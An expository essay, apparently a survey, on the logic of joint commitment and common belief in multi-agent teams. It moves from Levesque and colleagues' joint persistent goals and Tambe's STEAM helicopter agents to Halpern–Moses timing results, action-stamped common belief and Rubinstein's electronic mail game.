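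The convoy is fragile even if neither of them discovers anything. Ann might make a turn, and Bob might wrongly conclude that she can no longer lead him and make other plans. Or Bob might stop because of car trouble, and Ann might conclude that he knows the way and drive on. Even if Ann would stop when Bob did, Bob may not know that, so he may be reluctant to pull over when he needs to. Such doubts can arise at any depth of nested beliefs, and they require only that a private discovery be possible.

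Common belief about each other's intentions is therefore not enough for a team. Philosophers have reached a similar view in a different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives the example of two people who each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow. Even if this is common knowledge between them, it does not follow that they intend to go together.

### From one agent's commitment to a joint one

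The definition of a joint commitment starts from the commitment of a single agent, which Levesque and colleagues call a persistent goal. As before, B_x p means that agent x believes p. Let ◇p mean that p is true now or will be at some later time, so that ¬◇p means p will never be true. Goal_x ◇p means that x wants p to come about, and UNTIL(r, s) means that s stays true at least until r becomes true. Then:

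PGOAL_x p = B_x ¬p ∧ Goal_x ◇p ∧ UNTIL(B_x p ∨ B_x ¬◇p ∨ B_x ¬q, Goal_x ◇p)

In words, x believes that p is false, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting this until x believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false. The statement q is x's reason for having the goal. If Bob wants to get home only to feed his cat, he can drop the goal when he hears that a neighbour has fed it.

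An obvious way to extend this to Ann and Bob is to treat the pair as one agent. Write CB for "Ann and Bob commonly believe that". Every belief in the definition becomes a common belief, and the goal becomes a mutual goal, MG, which is a common belief that both of them want p:

MG p = CB(Goal_a ◇p ∧ Goal_b ◇p)

First attempt: JPG p = CB ¬p ∧ MG p ∧ UNTIL(CB p ∨ CB ¬◇p ∨ CB ¬q, MG p)

JPG stands for "joint persistent goal". Under this definition, Ann and Bob commonly believe that p is false and that they both want p to become true. This mutual goal lasts until they commonly believe that p is true, that p is impossible, or that the reason for the goal no longer holds.

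Henry Kautz pointed out to the three researchers that the attempt fails when one agent discovers the outcome privately. Suppose Ann alone comes to believe that p is impossible. She stops wanting it, so the mutual goal is gone. But the definition requires the mutual goal to last until there is common belief about the outcome, and there is none yet. The last condition is therefore false, so the pair never had a joint persistent goal. The definition works only for pairs in which neither member could ever learn the outcome alone.

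If both members could instead drop the goal as soon as they no longer commonly believed it was achievable, the agreement would end whenever one of them became unsure about the other, which is how the convoy broke up.

Levesque and colleagues solve the problem by requiring less of each member once the plan is under way. Ann needs only a weak goal:

WG_a p = (¬B_a p ∧ Goal_a ◇p) ∨ (B_a p ∧ Goal_a ◇CB p) ∨ (B_a ¬◇p ∧ Goal_a ◇CB ¬◇p)

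This is true in three cases: Ann is still pursuing p, she believes p is true and wants this to become common belief, or she believes p will never be true and wants this to become common belief. In *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, Smith and Cohen later added a fourth case, in which she believes the reason q no longer holds and wants to make this common belief.

The final definition keeps the mutual goal at the start but replaces it with a weaker one, WMG, in the last clause:

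WMG p = CB(WG_a p ∧ WG_b p)

JPG p = CB ¬p ∧ MG p ∧ UNTIL(CB p ∨ CB ¬◇p ∨ CB ¬q, WMG p)

Ann and Bob begin with a common belief that p is false and that both want it to become true. Until they commonly believe that the matter is settled, they commonly believe that each has at least a weak goal. Ann can therefore assume only that Bob is either still working towards p or wants her to know why he has stopped.

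### What follows from the definition

Levesque and colleagues prove that a joint persistent goal gives each member an individual one. Leaving q aside, suppose that at some later time Ann believes neither that p is true nor that it never will be. The pair can't yet commonly believe either, because a common belief would include Ann's own, so her weak goal must still hold. Two of the weak goal's three cases require a belief she lacks, which leaves only the first, in which she still wants p. The result answers a puzzle raised by the philosopher John Searle, who held that joint intentions are more than a sum of individual ones but still had to explain where the individual ones come from.

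It also follows that Ann can give up the goal only because of what she believes about the goal itself, not merely because she suspects that Bob has given it up or that he suspects she has.

Two further theorems cover private discoveries. Suppose Ann comes to believe that p is impossible, and will not change her mind. She no longer wants p, so the joint persistent goal has ended. But that goal required the weak goals to last until the team had common belief about the outcome. Of the three cases, only the last now fits Ann, so she has a persistent goal of making it common belief that p is impossible. If she discovers instead that p is true, she has a persistent goal of making that common belief.

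In the convoy, p is the statement that Ann and Bob have just completed the action "while Bob does not know his way home, Ann leads and Bob follows". This action ends exactly when Bob knows the way. He can't simply drive off then, because he is committed to making it common belief that he knows, for instance by signalling. If Ann finds that she doesn't know where Bob lives, she has to tell him. The commitment also helps each driver interpret what the other does. If Bob pulls over without signalling, Ann has no reason to conclude that he knows the way, because if he did, he would be trying to tell her.

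Reporting usually takes communication, so the theory predicts when team members will talk to one another. Levesque and colleagues use it to explain why contracts normally name something concrete to deliver. Each party must do what it agreed to do and be able to show the other that it has done so. A contract that only required someone to think about something would therefore be strange.

They then define a joint intention as a joint persistent goal to perform an action together while commonly believing throughout that the members are doing so. This predicts that members will use signals such as "Ready" at the start and "Uh-huh" along the way to maintain the common belief. A joint intention does not imply that each member intends to do its own part whatever happens. Lifting one end of a piano is useless if nobody lifts the other, so a member who finds out that its partner cannot act may refuse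 to lift.

Under these commitments, a member that has heard nothing must keep working, even if it suspects that the work is pointless. Levesque and colleagues think this can be rational because the member knows its partner is committed to telling it if the goal becomes futile. If both instead stopped at the first suspicion, the project would collapse. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) similarly say that members accept the overhead of these commitments in return for sharing the work in a way that can survive certain failures and misunderstandings.

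The conditions for starting a joint commitment are very demanding. If Bob doubts that Ann wants the goal, there is no joint commitment, even if Ann thinks there is one. The same is true if Bob merely believes that Ann thinks he doubts her. Levesque and colleagues apply this to international treaties, which usually depend on ways of verifying what the other side does. Their definition specifies what the parties to a treaty must believe about each other, but it gives no way to detect a party that only pretends to be committed.

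### How a team forms

Smith and Cohen show how two software agents could establish a joint commitment by exchanging messages. Suppose Ann asks Bob to do something. Even before he replies, she is committed to the goal that he do it, and she must tell him if she discovers that the task is finished, impossible or no longer needed. If she thinks her request did not get through, she tries again. Bob can release her by refusing, or commit himself in the same way by confirming.

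They prove that if Ann and Bob commonly know that she has made the request and that he has then confirmed it, they have a joint persistent goal. The proof assumes agents are sincere, meaning they never want others to believe something false, though they may still pass on their own mistakes.

### How much of the plan must members know?

Joint intention theory specifies what members must believe about the goal and about each other's commitment to it, but not how they divide up the work. Grosz and Kraus (1996) address this division in their theory of SharedPlans, presented in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*. In their main example, Kate and Dan decide to make dinner for friends. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together.

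When this plan is complete, Kate and Dan commonly believe that each intends that they make the dinner, and that these three steps are a way to make it. They also commonly believe that Kate intends to make the appetizer, that she has some workable plan for it, and that Dan intends that she be able to carry it out. The same is true of Dan's lasagna, with the roles reversed. Dan doesn't have to know which recipe Kate is using. But the dessert is a joint task, so they must have a common belief about how they will make it.

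Grosz and Kraus call Dan's attitude to Kate's appetizer "intending that". He can't intend to make it, because that is her job, but he can intend that she succeed. If they both need the same pan at the same time, this intention gives him a reason to tell her about the conflict.

It can also give members a reason to report. If Kate finds she can't make the appetizer but still intends that the dinner take place, she will try to tell Dan, provided she thinks telling him will help. If she decides to drop out, whether she tells him depends on what else she wants, such as to cook with him again. Grosz and Kraus consider this an advantage over joint intention theory, whose communication requirement they call "strong and rigid". Their approach is more realistic and lets designers choose how much their agents communicate. But it also makes silence less informative. If Ann knows that Bob might leave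 the convoy without a word, she is again unsure what his pulling over means.

Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge (2004), in *A Tuning Machine for Cooperative Problem Solving*, doubt that any single definition fits all groups. In one of their examples, researchers plan a proof together and check one another's work. In a contrasting example, spies are all helping to locate the same man, but one mastermind has made the plan and tells each spy only what he needs for his own part. A spy may not know the goal or who else is involved.

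They therefore define five grades of collective commitment. In all five, the plan would in fact achieve the goal, and for every action in it some member has made a commitment to a member of the group, usually someone else. The grades differ in what the whole group must commonly believe:

| Grade | That all members intend the goal | That the plan would achieve it | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
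| Robust | Required | Required | Each particular commitment | A small company whose team members all own shares |
| Strong | Required | Required | Only that someone has taken on each action | A company with leaders and separate sub-teams |
| Weak | Required | Not required | Only that someone has taken on each action | A multinational with a planning department |
| Team | Required | Not required | Nothing required | A company that places limited trust in its employees |
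| Distributed | Not required | Not required | Nothing required | Spies, or outside contractors |

Knowing each commitment is more demanding than knowing that someone has committed to each action. Suppose three people each take on a different job by promising one of the others to do it. All three may commonly believe that somebody has promised to do each job, even though only the two people involved in a promise commonly believe that it was made. If something goes wrong, a group that does not know who has promised what cannot revise the promises together.

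In the robust and strong grades, but not necessarily in the weaker ones, the group commonly believes that it has a commitment of that grade. Even a distributed commitment involves some common belief. When one agent promises another to do something, the two must by definition commonly believe that the first intends to do it and that the second wants it done. A spy therefore has common belief with whoever gave him his task, but he has accepted only the task. If a decision requires everyone to accept the joint plan, a distributed commitment is not enough.

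Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge leave it to designers to choose a grade, weighing the effort of communicating against the benefits of shared beliefs. Automated reasoning about these commitments can also be slow, because their logic is EXPTIME-hard. In the worst case, the time needed to check whether one statement follows from others grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

### STEAM, a test in running systems

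*Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes a 1990s program that applied the theory. Tambe and his colleagues had built simulated helicopter pilots for military training and written separate coordination rules for each situation they foresaw. As the teams and missions grew, the pilots failed in unexpected ways. In one exercise, the commander ended an engagement and flew home alone, leaving his company at the battle position. In another, the only scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.

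Tambe replaced these rules with STEAM, a general model of teamwork with 283 rules. Agents begin a team activity by forming a joint intention. The leader broadcasts a request, the others reply in turn, and nobody starts until everyone has confirmed. An agent that discovers a reason to end the activity must first update the team's shared view of the situation, so the commander has to tell his company that the engagement is over before he leaves. STEAM also represents which members' roles are essential. When the only scout crashes, the others can infer that the mission has failed and go home.

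In the theory Tambe draws on, a joint commitment forms only if every member accepts it. STEAM simplifies this by having a subordinate that initially disagrees give way to the leader. STEAM therefore ensures that members start together, but it does not address how agents with different preferences would come to accept the same plan.

Reporting everything to everyone would have required far too many messages. A STEAM agent therefore compares the cost of a message with the expected cost of silence, and reports the end of an activity only if:

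τ × C_mt > C_c

Here τ is the probability that the others do not already share the information, C_mt is the cost to the team if they don't, and C_c is the cost of the message. Suppose a message costs 1 and there is a 5% chance that the others lack the information. If their ignorance would cost the team 100, the expected loss from silence is 5, so the agent reports. If it would cost 10, the expected loss is 0.5, so the agent says nothing. STEAM used only rough values such as "low" and "high". In good visibility, its pilots did not announce reaching a point on their route, but they did report enemy tanks.

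STEAM avoided almost all of the earlier failures in benchmark runs of the attack missions. Tambe reused all 283 rules for a second set of missions, in which helicopters escorted troop transports, and 110 of them for simulated football. He also compared three kinds of team. "Balanced" teams used the cost rule, "cautious" teams always communicated, and "reckless" teams communicated only when silence would be very harmful.

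With four helicopters on the attack mission, the balanced and cautious teams succeeded under all six sets of conditions Tambe tried, which varied factors such as visibility and the penalty for sending messages. The cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the balanced team. With more than six helicopters, the cautious team could no longer run in real time on the computer he used. The reckless team failed. Under normal conditions, it got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent a message that the others needed. On the transport mission, a reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages but performed badly when the transports arrived late, while the balanced team coped with the delay.

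The improvement over the hand-written rules is good evidence that a general commitment to report is useful. The comparison of the three teams is weaker evidence that a team needs common belief. Tambe points out that the theory requires a commitment to reach common belief, which agents may reach without a message if they can all see the same thing. But his rule also keeps an agent silent when the others may well be ignorant, as long as their ignorance would do little harm. The balanced team did well partly because it did not require common belief about everything.

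### Can a group intend something without common belief?

In *Group Intentions*, Singh (1990) objects to explaining the intentions of groups by common belief. Employees of a large corporation contribute to its actions without knowing who most of their colleagues are. An army may include drafted pacifists who do not share its aims, and the US Senate intends whatever more than half of its members intend. An ant colony can work as a group even if no ant is aware of belonging to one. In Singh's view, accounts based on common belief ignore the structure of such groups and require too much reasoning and communication. He also thinks that requiring members to tell the others when they drop an intention makes sense only sometimes.

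Singh defines a group's intentions from an observer's point of view. The group intends whatever must come about if its members successfully carry out their strategies while interacting as the group's structure requires. He illustrates this with a pursuit game on a grid, in which four blue agents try to surround a red one before it reaches the edge. Each blue agent heads for a different one of the four squares above, below, left and right of the red agent. If all four succeed, they win, so the group intends to win, although each agent intends only to reach its own square and may know nothing of the others' plans.

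Singh also argues against the common-belief accounts by considering a group with a single member. Such a group should intend exactly what its member intends, but on these accounts the member must also believe that it has the intention, believe that it believes this, and so on. Defenders of joint intention theory can reply that the theory assumes agents have perfect introspection about their beliefs and goals, so the extra levels of belief add nothing when there is only one agent. Levesque and colleagues prove that a joint persistent goal then reduces to an individual one. This reply does not work for agents without such introspection, which Singh also wants his theory to cover.

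Most of his examples are not cases of unanimous acceptance. Ants do not accept proposals, and a Senate majority can pass a law over the minority's objections. The pursuit game is more relevant, because it shows that agents can carry out a joint plan without beliefs about one another if someone has given them compatible parts that they reliably play. But an agent who must decide whether to take part needs beliefs about the others. Ann loses 3 if she acts alone, so Bob's having a suitable strategy helps her only if she has some reason to believe that he has one.

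Singh brings beliefs back in for groups that must cope with more varied conditions. For example, a blue agent that is aware of the group's aim could delay reaching its own square to keep the red agent from escaping. He offers a series of stronger definitions in which members know more about one another. The strongest includes common belief and is close to Grosz and Sidner's account.

### When common belief is out of reach

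Levesque and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that a team can always eventually reach common belief about the outcome. This is a serious restriction, since messages that may get lost cannot create common knowledge, nor can they create common belief if the agents allow for that possibility. Tambe had STEAM's leader repeat a request when nobody answered, but he left the general problem of unreliable channels to future work.

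At the end of a plan, a member may never finish reporting. Suppose Bob learns that the goal is impossible and can reach Ann only by an unreliable messenger. He can keep sending messages, but they never produce common belief, so his commitment never ends. Levesque and colleagues suggest using the reason q as an escape clause. For example, q could be the condition that a certain date has not yet passed. If Ann and Bob share a calendar, then once the date passes they will have common belief that it has, without exchanging any messages, and both will be free of the commitment. Until then, Ann may keep working toward the impossible goal.

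An expiry date does not help at the start, when the members must already commonly believe that they all want the goal. Smith and Cohen's theorem does not remove this difficulty, because it applies only once the request and the confirmation are common knowledge. If agents trusted that every message arrives, they could form common beliefs, but Bob would believe in a joint commitment that did not exist if his confirmation got lost. Meir Friedenberg and Joseph Halpern argue that agents can act jointly without ever having common belief in the standard sense.

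## The view that belief at the moment of acting is enough

Uncertainty about delivery times can prevent common knowledge even when no messages are lost. Suppose every message from Ann reaches Bob, but takes either one second or two, and neither of them can tell which. What she told him then never becomes common knowledge, however long they wait. Halpern and Moses discovered this, and economists call it the Halpern–Moses paradox, because people and computers with imperfect timing coordinate all the time. One explanation is that agents who act at different times each need the right beliefs only when they act, so they never need common knowledge, or even common belief, at any single moment.

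### Why the uncertainty never wears off

Everyone must gain common knowledge of a fact at the same instant. If a fact is common knowledge between Ann and Bob, both know that it is, by the fixed-point equivalence. If it is not, neither can know that it is, because nobody can know a falsehood. So both of their local states must change at the moment the fact becomes common knowledge.

*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) uses two histories to show why a small uncertainty rules this out. Ann sends Bob a single message at time t, they have no other contact, and their clocks may differ by a second.

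1. In the first history both clocks are right, and the message arrives at t + 1.
2. In the second, Ann's clock is right but Bob's is one second slow. The message arrives at t + 2, when his clock shows t + 1.

Suppose that in the first history the content of the message first becomes common knowledge at some later time s. Ann then knows at s that it is common knowledge. Her local state at s is the same in the second history, so she knows this there too, and it must be true. Bob must then also know it at s in the second history. But his clock shows s − 1 at that moment, and he has seen exactly what he had seen at s − 1 in the first history, when the content was not yet common knowledge, so he cannot know that it is. This contradiction shows that the content never becomes common knowledge in the first history.

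A reply from Bob does not help. If it also takes one or two seconds, Ann may learn that the round trip took three, but she still can't tell whether her message or his was the slow one, and the same argument applies. The obstacle is uncertainty about the delay, not the delay itself. If both knew that delivery took exactly one second, or if they shared a clock and Ann wrote the time on her message, they would soon have common knowledge.

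Halpern and Moses also work out that when a message takes either no time or one second to arrive, each further level of "Ann knows that Bob knows" takes another second. After an hour, Ann and Bob have 3,600 levels, but they never have all of them.

No real clock is perfect, and no two people take in a sentence at exactly the same instant. Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, people cannot gain common knowledge of any new fact, even from a public announcement. The muddy children gain it from their father's announcement only if we assume they all hear and understand him at the same time. Gonczarowski and Moses add that nothing said in a video call becomes common knowledge, and neither does a deal that two people seal with a handshake.

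Halpern and Moses reply that agents can often act safely as if they had common knowledge, provided they never come across evidence that they lack it. The children, for example, will never find out that one of them understood a split second late. But when the sites of a database record a transaction at slightly different times, their records conflict for a while, and an agent that relies on them then may make a mistake.

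*Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) gives a more drastic reply, that ordinary people do not share common knowledge and the theories describe ideally rational people, who differ from us in kind. This saves the theories, but they no longer predict what we do, so they are of little use to Ann and Bob.

### Two generals and a set of traps

Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) argue in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* that joint action does not require common belief, using a new story about generals. General Y stands on a hill above an enemy she is too weak to defeat alone. She knows that General Z, who has no idea the enemy is there, will reach the hill at noon the next day, but she has to move on before then. Following the training that all generals receive, she sets traps to delay the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning, she receives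 a false report that Z and his troops have been captured, and concludes that the enemy will escape. Z arrives at noon and attacks, the traps stop the retreat, and the enemy loses.

The two generals seem to have defeated the enemy jointly, but they never had common belief about what they were doing. Before noon Z did not believe there was an enemy to fight, and from 11:30 on Y did not believe that Z would come.

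Their beliefs did fit together when each of them acted. When Y set the traps, she believed that Z would attack and that, when he did, he would believe she had set them. When Z attacked, he believed that Y had set the traps expecting him to attack. These beliefs about each other's beliefs continue without end.

To define this state, Friedenberg and Halpern assign each agent i a time t(i, r) in each run r. Then:

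E^time φ is true in run r if and only if each member i of the group believes φ at time t(i, r).

C^time φ = E^time φ ∧ E^time E^time φ ∧ …

They call the second state time-stamped common belief. Halpern and Moses had earlier defined a version for knowledge in which the relevant time was a fixed reading on each agent's own clock. Here the relevant time can be that of any event, such as the laying of the traps.

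In a second version of the story, Y lays traps south of a town and then more traps to the west, so no single time covers her part. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore mark every point at which an agent is acting on the group's plan, and define action-stamped common belief:

E^act φ is true in a run if and only if each member of the group believes φ whenever that member is acting on the plan in that run.

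C^act φ = E^act φ ∧ E^act E^act φ ∧ …

An agent may act many times, once or never. Only its beliefs when it acts count, so Y's loss of hope at 11:30 makes no difference.

The definition also works for groups whose members change. The first firefighters at a burning building start work before anyone knows who else will come. We define such a group as a function S that gives its members at each point, and check an agent's beliefs only when it is both acting and a member. Alpturer and colleagues treat the agents that have not crashed as a group of this kind.

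### When joint behaviour needs these beliefs

Jasper and Horace, two crooks, independently decide to rob the same bank on the same day. Each knows how to disable only half of the security systems, and by luck they know different halves. Both get away with a small fortune, and neither learns that the other was there. Friedenberg and Halpern do not count this as joint behaviour, because neither man did his part believing that the other would do his.

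They turn this into a condition. Let χ be the statement that, throughout the run, every member of the group acts whenever it is supposed to. The condition, which they call JB, is that at every point of the model, any member who is acting believes χ. They then prove two theorems:

- If JB holds in a model, C^act χ is true at every point of the model.
- If C^act χ is true at every point of the model, JB holds.

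The proof of the first theorem adapts the reachability test for common knowledge. A step goes from a run to any point that some member considers possible while acting in that run. C^act χ is true in a run exactly when χ is true at every point reachable from it in one or more steps. The last step to any reachable point comes from a member who considered that point possible while acting. By JB, that member believed χ, so χ is true at every point it considered possible, including this one.

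For the second theorem, the first level of C^act χ is E^act χ. If E^act χ is true at every point, every member believes χ whenever it acts, which is JB.

If the members must all act simultaneously, ordinary common belief is again necessary. For actions in a fixed order, Moses had shown only that later agents must know about earlier ones. JB also includes the beliefs that the first agent needs about the later ones. Without those beliefs, General Y would have had no reason to set traps.

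The proofs are very short, and the condition already largely contains the result. Friedenberg and Halpern point out that χ plays no special part, since if agents act only when they believe some other statement φ, then φ is action-stamped common belief. The higher levels of belief all come from requiring JB at every point of the model, including points that exist only because some agent considers them possible.

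Suppose that Ann and Bob each act in the belief that both will do their part, but Ann thinks Bob may be someone who acts on a whim. Then the model contains a point at which Bob acts without believing χ. JB fails there, and Ann does not believe that Bob believes χ when he acts. Bob does believe it, however, and the two act with the same confidence in each other's actions as they would if Ann had no such doubt. So they needed only the first level of belief to act together on this occasion. The endless hierarchy is necessary only for groups in which nobody can imagine a member acting without the belief. A designer can build software agents that never act without it and can tell each one how the others work, but nobody can guarantee the same of people.

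Action-stamped common belief is sufficient to satisfy the condition on beliefs, but it does not guarantee that the plan will succeed. If the enemy really had captured Z, Y would still have held the same beliefs and set her traps, but the plan would have failed.

Friedenberg and Halpern left open whether action-stamped common belief has a complete set of axioms and how hard it is for a computer to reason about. Nobody appears to have published such a set since.

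### A robot that arrives late

The difference between the two kinds of common belief can have practical consequences. In an example from Friedenberg and Halpern, an earthquake has brought down a large building. Rescuers can enter it safely, but trying to leave might disturb the structure. The commander can wait a week for a heavy machine that will lift the roof on its own, or send in a team to reinforce parts of the roof so that a more easily available robot can remove it piece by piece. Reinforcing the roof makes it even more dangerous to leave before the robot has finished.

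The commander sends the team in and tells them to expect the robot in two to three hours. Many other buildings have collapsed, so the robot takes nearly eight. When it arrives, the commander enters the plan into its system and confirms that the team has reinforced the roof.

If the robot is programmed to require common belief, it will not start. After such a delay, it has to consider it possible that the rescuers have given up on it and expect to wait for the heavy machine. This rules out common belief even if the rescuers have not lost hope, so everyone waits a week. If the robot is programmed to require action-stamped common belief, it starts at once. The rescuers believed that the robot would come when they reinforced the roof, and the robot has the corresponding beliefs about them as it begins.

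This is a strong case against designers requiring common belief, but a weaker one for requiring the whole action-stamped hierarchy. The rescuers have finished their part by the time the robot arrives, so the robot mainly needs to know that the roof is ready. The rescuers, rather than the robot, took a risk on someone else's future action, and they had to rely on the commander's estimate.

### Common knowledge between events

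Gonczarowski and Moses developed a similar idea independently, but they wanted to repair the definition of common knowledge itself. They give each agent i a local event e_i, meaning an event that agent i always recognises when it occurs, such as sending or receiving a message. Then:

K_i@e φ is true in a history if and only if e_i occurs at some time in that history and, whenever it does, agent i knows φ.

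E@e φ is true when K_i@e φ is true for every member i, and C@e φ is again the infinite conjunction of E@e φ, E@e E@e φ and so on. In the case of Ann's message, C@e φ means that φ is common knowledge between Ann when she sends the message and Bob when he receives it. This is true or false of a whole history.

An induction rule makes the infinite list manageable:

If φ implies E@e φ in every history, then φ implies C@e φ.

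If φ implies E@e φ, then applying E@e to both sides shows that E@e φ implies E@e E@e φ, and so on up the levels. Let φ be "Ann sends this message at some time in the history". If φ is true, Ann knows it as she sends the message. The message always arrives, and when it does, Bob knows that she sent it. So φ implies E@e φ and all the higher levels, whether the message takes one second or two.

The two events must co-occur, which means that in every possible history either both occur, perhaps at different times, or neither does. Suppose that one of the events guarantees φ, as when Ann sends the message only in good conditions. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that the events then co-occur if and only if φ is common knowledge between them whenever any of them occurs. Co-occurrence implies common knowledge by the induction rule, because an agent who recognises its own event knows that all the others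 occur too. The converse follows from the definition, since common knowledge between events requires every one of them to occur.

The events can be far apart in time. A note sent by carrier pigeon can take seven or eight hours to arrive, and its content will still be common knowledge between sender and receiver if pigeons always get through. In the film *Back to the Future II*, Doc Brown sends a letter in 1885 that reaches Marty McFly in 1955, decades after Doc's death. Gonczarowski and Moses count its content as common knowledge too.

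They apply the definition to a new version of the coordinated attack problem. Two generals want to attack together at sundown if conditions are good, and each must start preparing at least an hour before. They want to avoid preparing for an attack that never happens, attacking alone, and attacking in bad conditions. Around noon, one general learns whether conditions will be good and sends a courier to the other. The courier always arrives, but takes between one and two hours. Neither has an accurate clock, and they can recognise only sunrise, noon and sundown.

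If the generals wait for ordinary common knowledge that conditions are good, they will not have it before sundown, which is too late to prepare. But the first can begin preparing when she sends the courier with good news, and the second can begin when he receives it. Neither general can do better by changing strategy alone, so the plan is an equilibrium.

The same analysis covers a family of attack games in which a failed attack carries an infinite penalty. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that the generals do best if they pass on everything they have observed and follow one rule. Each attacks as soon as there is some pair of events between which it is common knowledge that conditions are good and that both events happen before the generals' deadlines. These strategies form an equilibrium in which no attack fails, and no other strategies that avoid failure do better in any circumstances.

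The events need not be the two ends of one message. In one of these games, the second general may arrive too late to take part. If he arrives in time, he immediately sends "I'm alive!", without waiting to hear from the first general. She attacks if she has received this message and conditions are good, and he attacks if he has received her message that conditions are good.

### If the message may go astray

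The two new notions differ when message delivery is unreliable. Action-stamped common belief concerns what an agent believes if it acts. Common knowledge between events requires that every agent's event occur and that the agents have knowledge, which cannot be false.

In the four-world model, suppose Ann does her part as soon as she sees that conditions are good, and Bob does his as soon as he hears from her. Neither acts without knowing that conditions are good (g), so g is action-stamped common belief in all four worlds, by the general form of Friedenberg and Halpern's theorem. These worlds include w0, where Ann's message gets lost and she loses 3 by acting alone, and even v, where conditions are bad and nobody acts.

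Ann, as she sends the message, and Bob, as he receives it, do not have common knowledge of g in any of the four worlds. In w0 she sends the message but he never receives it, so the two events do not both occur, and Ann cannot rule out w0 when she sends it. Similarly, Gonczarowski and Moses note that action-stamped common belief arises in Rubinstein's electronic mail game but their own notion does not. They regard this as a merit of their notion, because the agents in that game fail to coordinate as they would if they had common knowledge.

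JB concerns χ rather than g, and whether it holds depends on when Bob is supposed to act. If he is supposed to act whenever conditions are good, χ is false in w0. Ann can't rule out w0, so she does not believe χ when she acts, and JB fails. If Bob is supposed to act only after hearing from her, χ is true in all four worlds and JB holds, but Ann still loses 3 whenever her message doesn't reach him. An agent deciding whether to accept a plan therefore has to ask both whether everyone will do what they are supposed to do and whether the plan will succeed.

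### Do agents need beliefs about one another's intentions?

Friedenberg and Halpern's condition concerns what the others will do, not what they want. Many philosophers have also required common knowledge of the participants' intentions. Blomberg (2016), in *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency*, objects that they have mostly taken this requirement for granted. He argues that people can be jointly responsible for an action, and can treat each other as partners rather than mere tools, without such common knowledge.

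In his counterexample, as Friedenberg and Halpern describe it, someone wrongly believes that the others do not share his aim but expects them to act as he needs. For instance, Ann might think that Bob is helping only for the money, when he cares about the result as much as she does. Friedenberg and Halpern find the argument convincing and see no conflict with their theorems, which require beliefs only about actions.

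A group may also be able to act together with only one well-informed member. Roy and Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Shared intentions, loose groups, and pooled knowledge*, describe two house painters who can communicate only through their forewoman, Claire. She has told each of them that they are part of a team, that she has told the others the same, and that she will coordinate the work. Neither painter knows how much the other has heard about what Claire said to whom, so common knowledge fails at some level, but the team still paints the house.

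Roy and Schwenkenbecher explain this using the concept of pooled knowledge. A group has pooled knowledge of a fact when at least one member knows it and the group would still have distributed knowledge of it if no single member did. Claire knows that everyone intends to paint the house. If she forgot, the group would still have distributed knowledge of this, because each member knows their own intention. A member in Claire's position who shares the group's aim and realises how much more she knows than the others has good reason to coordinate them.

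But the painters rely on Claire to tell them that there is a team and that she is organising it, and Roy and Schwenkenbecher accept that a coordinator must make her role at least somewhat clear to the others. Pooled knowledge therefore explains why somebody would step forward, but the painters' willingness to start work depends on what she then tells them. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest studying when pooled knowledge leads to action-stamped common belief. Here, the answer would depend on whether a painter can imagine a colleague working just for the wages, without considering what the rest of the team will do.

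The philosopher Kirk Ludwig goes further and argues that people can share an intention while doubting that the others will do their part. In an example that Roy and Schwenkenbecher report, two survivors of a nuclear strike launch a retaliatory strike together. They cannot communicate, and each thinks it very unlikely that the other is alive. Ludwig thinks it is enough that each intends to contribute to something they do together under a common plan.

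Friedenberg and Halpern answer that this is a broader kind of cooperation than the one they define. The survivors do not believe χ, so they do not meet JB. This settles only whether the case fits their definition. Whether it makes sense to act on a slim chance depends on how much an agent would lose by acting alone, which is presumably little for the survivors but a lot for Ann.

### What a glance leaves open

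Attaching beliefs to events overcomes uncertainty about timing, but agents may also be unsure exactly what the others have seen. Lederman's sailboat example isolates this difficulty. Two game show contestants, Roman and Columba, each have a button. They see a toy boat with a 100 cm mast and then a second with a 300 cm mast. If the second mast is taller than the first and both press, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses in any other case pays $100.

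Both can see that the second mast is taller, and each can see the other looking. But nobody judges height exactly. If the margin of error is 10 cm, Roman must allow that the mast looks only 290 cm tall to Columba, who would then have to allow that it looks 280 cm tall to Roman. Twenty such steps lead to a possibility in which the mast is no taller than the first mast, so the players don't have common knowledge that it is taller. If each player pressed only when certain both that the mast was taller and that the other would press, neither would ever press.

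Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, agree that common knowledge fails here but argue that it is still public that the mast is taller than 100 cm. They use Lewis's original analysis, in which a shared situation gives everyone reason to believe a fact, reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it, and so on. A person can have reason to believe something without being able to rule out the opposite. Roman can't rule out a mast of 290 cm, but that doesn't give him reason to believe that the mast is that tall. The chain of possibilities therefore doesn't produce a matching chain of reasons, and the players still have reason, at every level, to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

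Lewis's condition captures the sense in which the fact is out in the open. But Roy and Schwenkenbecher had objected that it can hold when nobody knows anything about what the others know, which makes it too weak to explain how a group coordinates. A reason to believe that the other player will press also has to be strong enough for the stakes. If Roman assigns probability p to success, pressing is worth 1,000p − 100(1 − p) dollars to him, so he gains on average if p is above 1/11. Ann's threshold is 3/4.

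## The view that high confidence is enough

People often accept a plan that may fail, because its chance of success is high enough for what is at stake. If Ann gains 1 from success and loses 3 from failure, she needs a probability of success of at least 3/4. In general, an agent who gains 1 from success and loses M from failure needs a probability of at least M/(M + 1). If Ann would lose 99 by acting alone, she would need 99%.

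The plan succeeds only if conditions are good and Bob acts too, so Ann's p depends on how confident she thinks Bob is, and Bob's p depends in the same way on how confident he thinks Ann is. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which no number of messages makes them both confident enough, though a few might seem sufficient.

### The electronic mail game

Suppose conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and only Ann can see which. If they are good, her computer sends a message to Bob's. Each computer then automatically replies to every message it receives. Each message has a 1 in 100 chance of being lost, and the exchange ends when one is. Ann and Bob each see how many messages their own computer has sent and received, and then decide whether to act. In good conditions, an average of 99 messages arrive.

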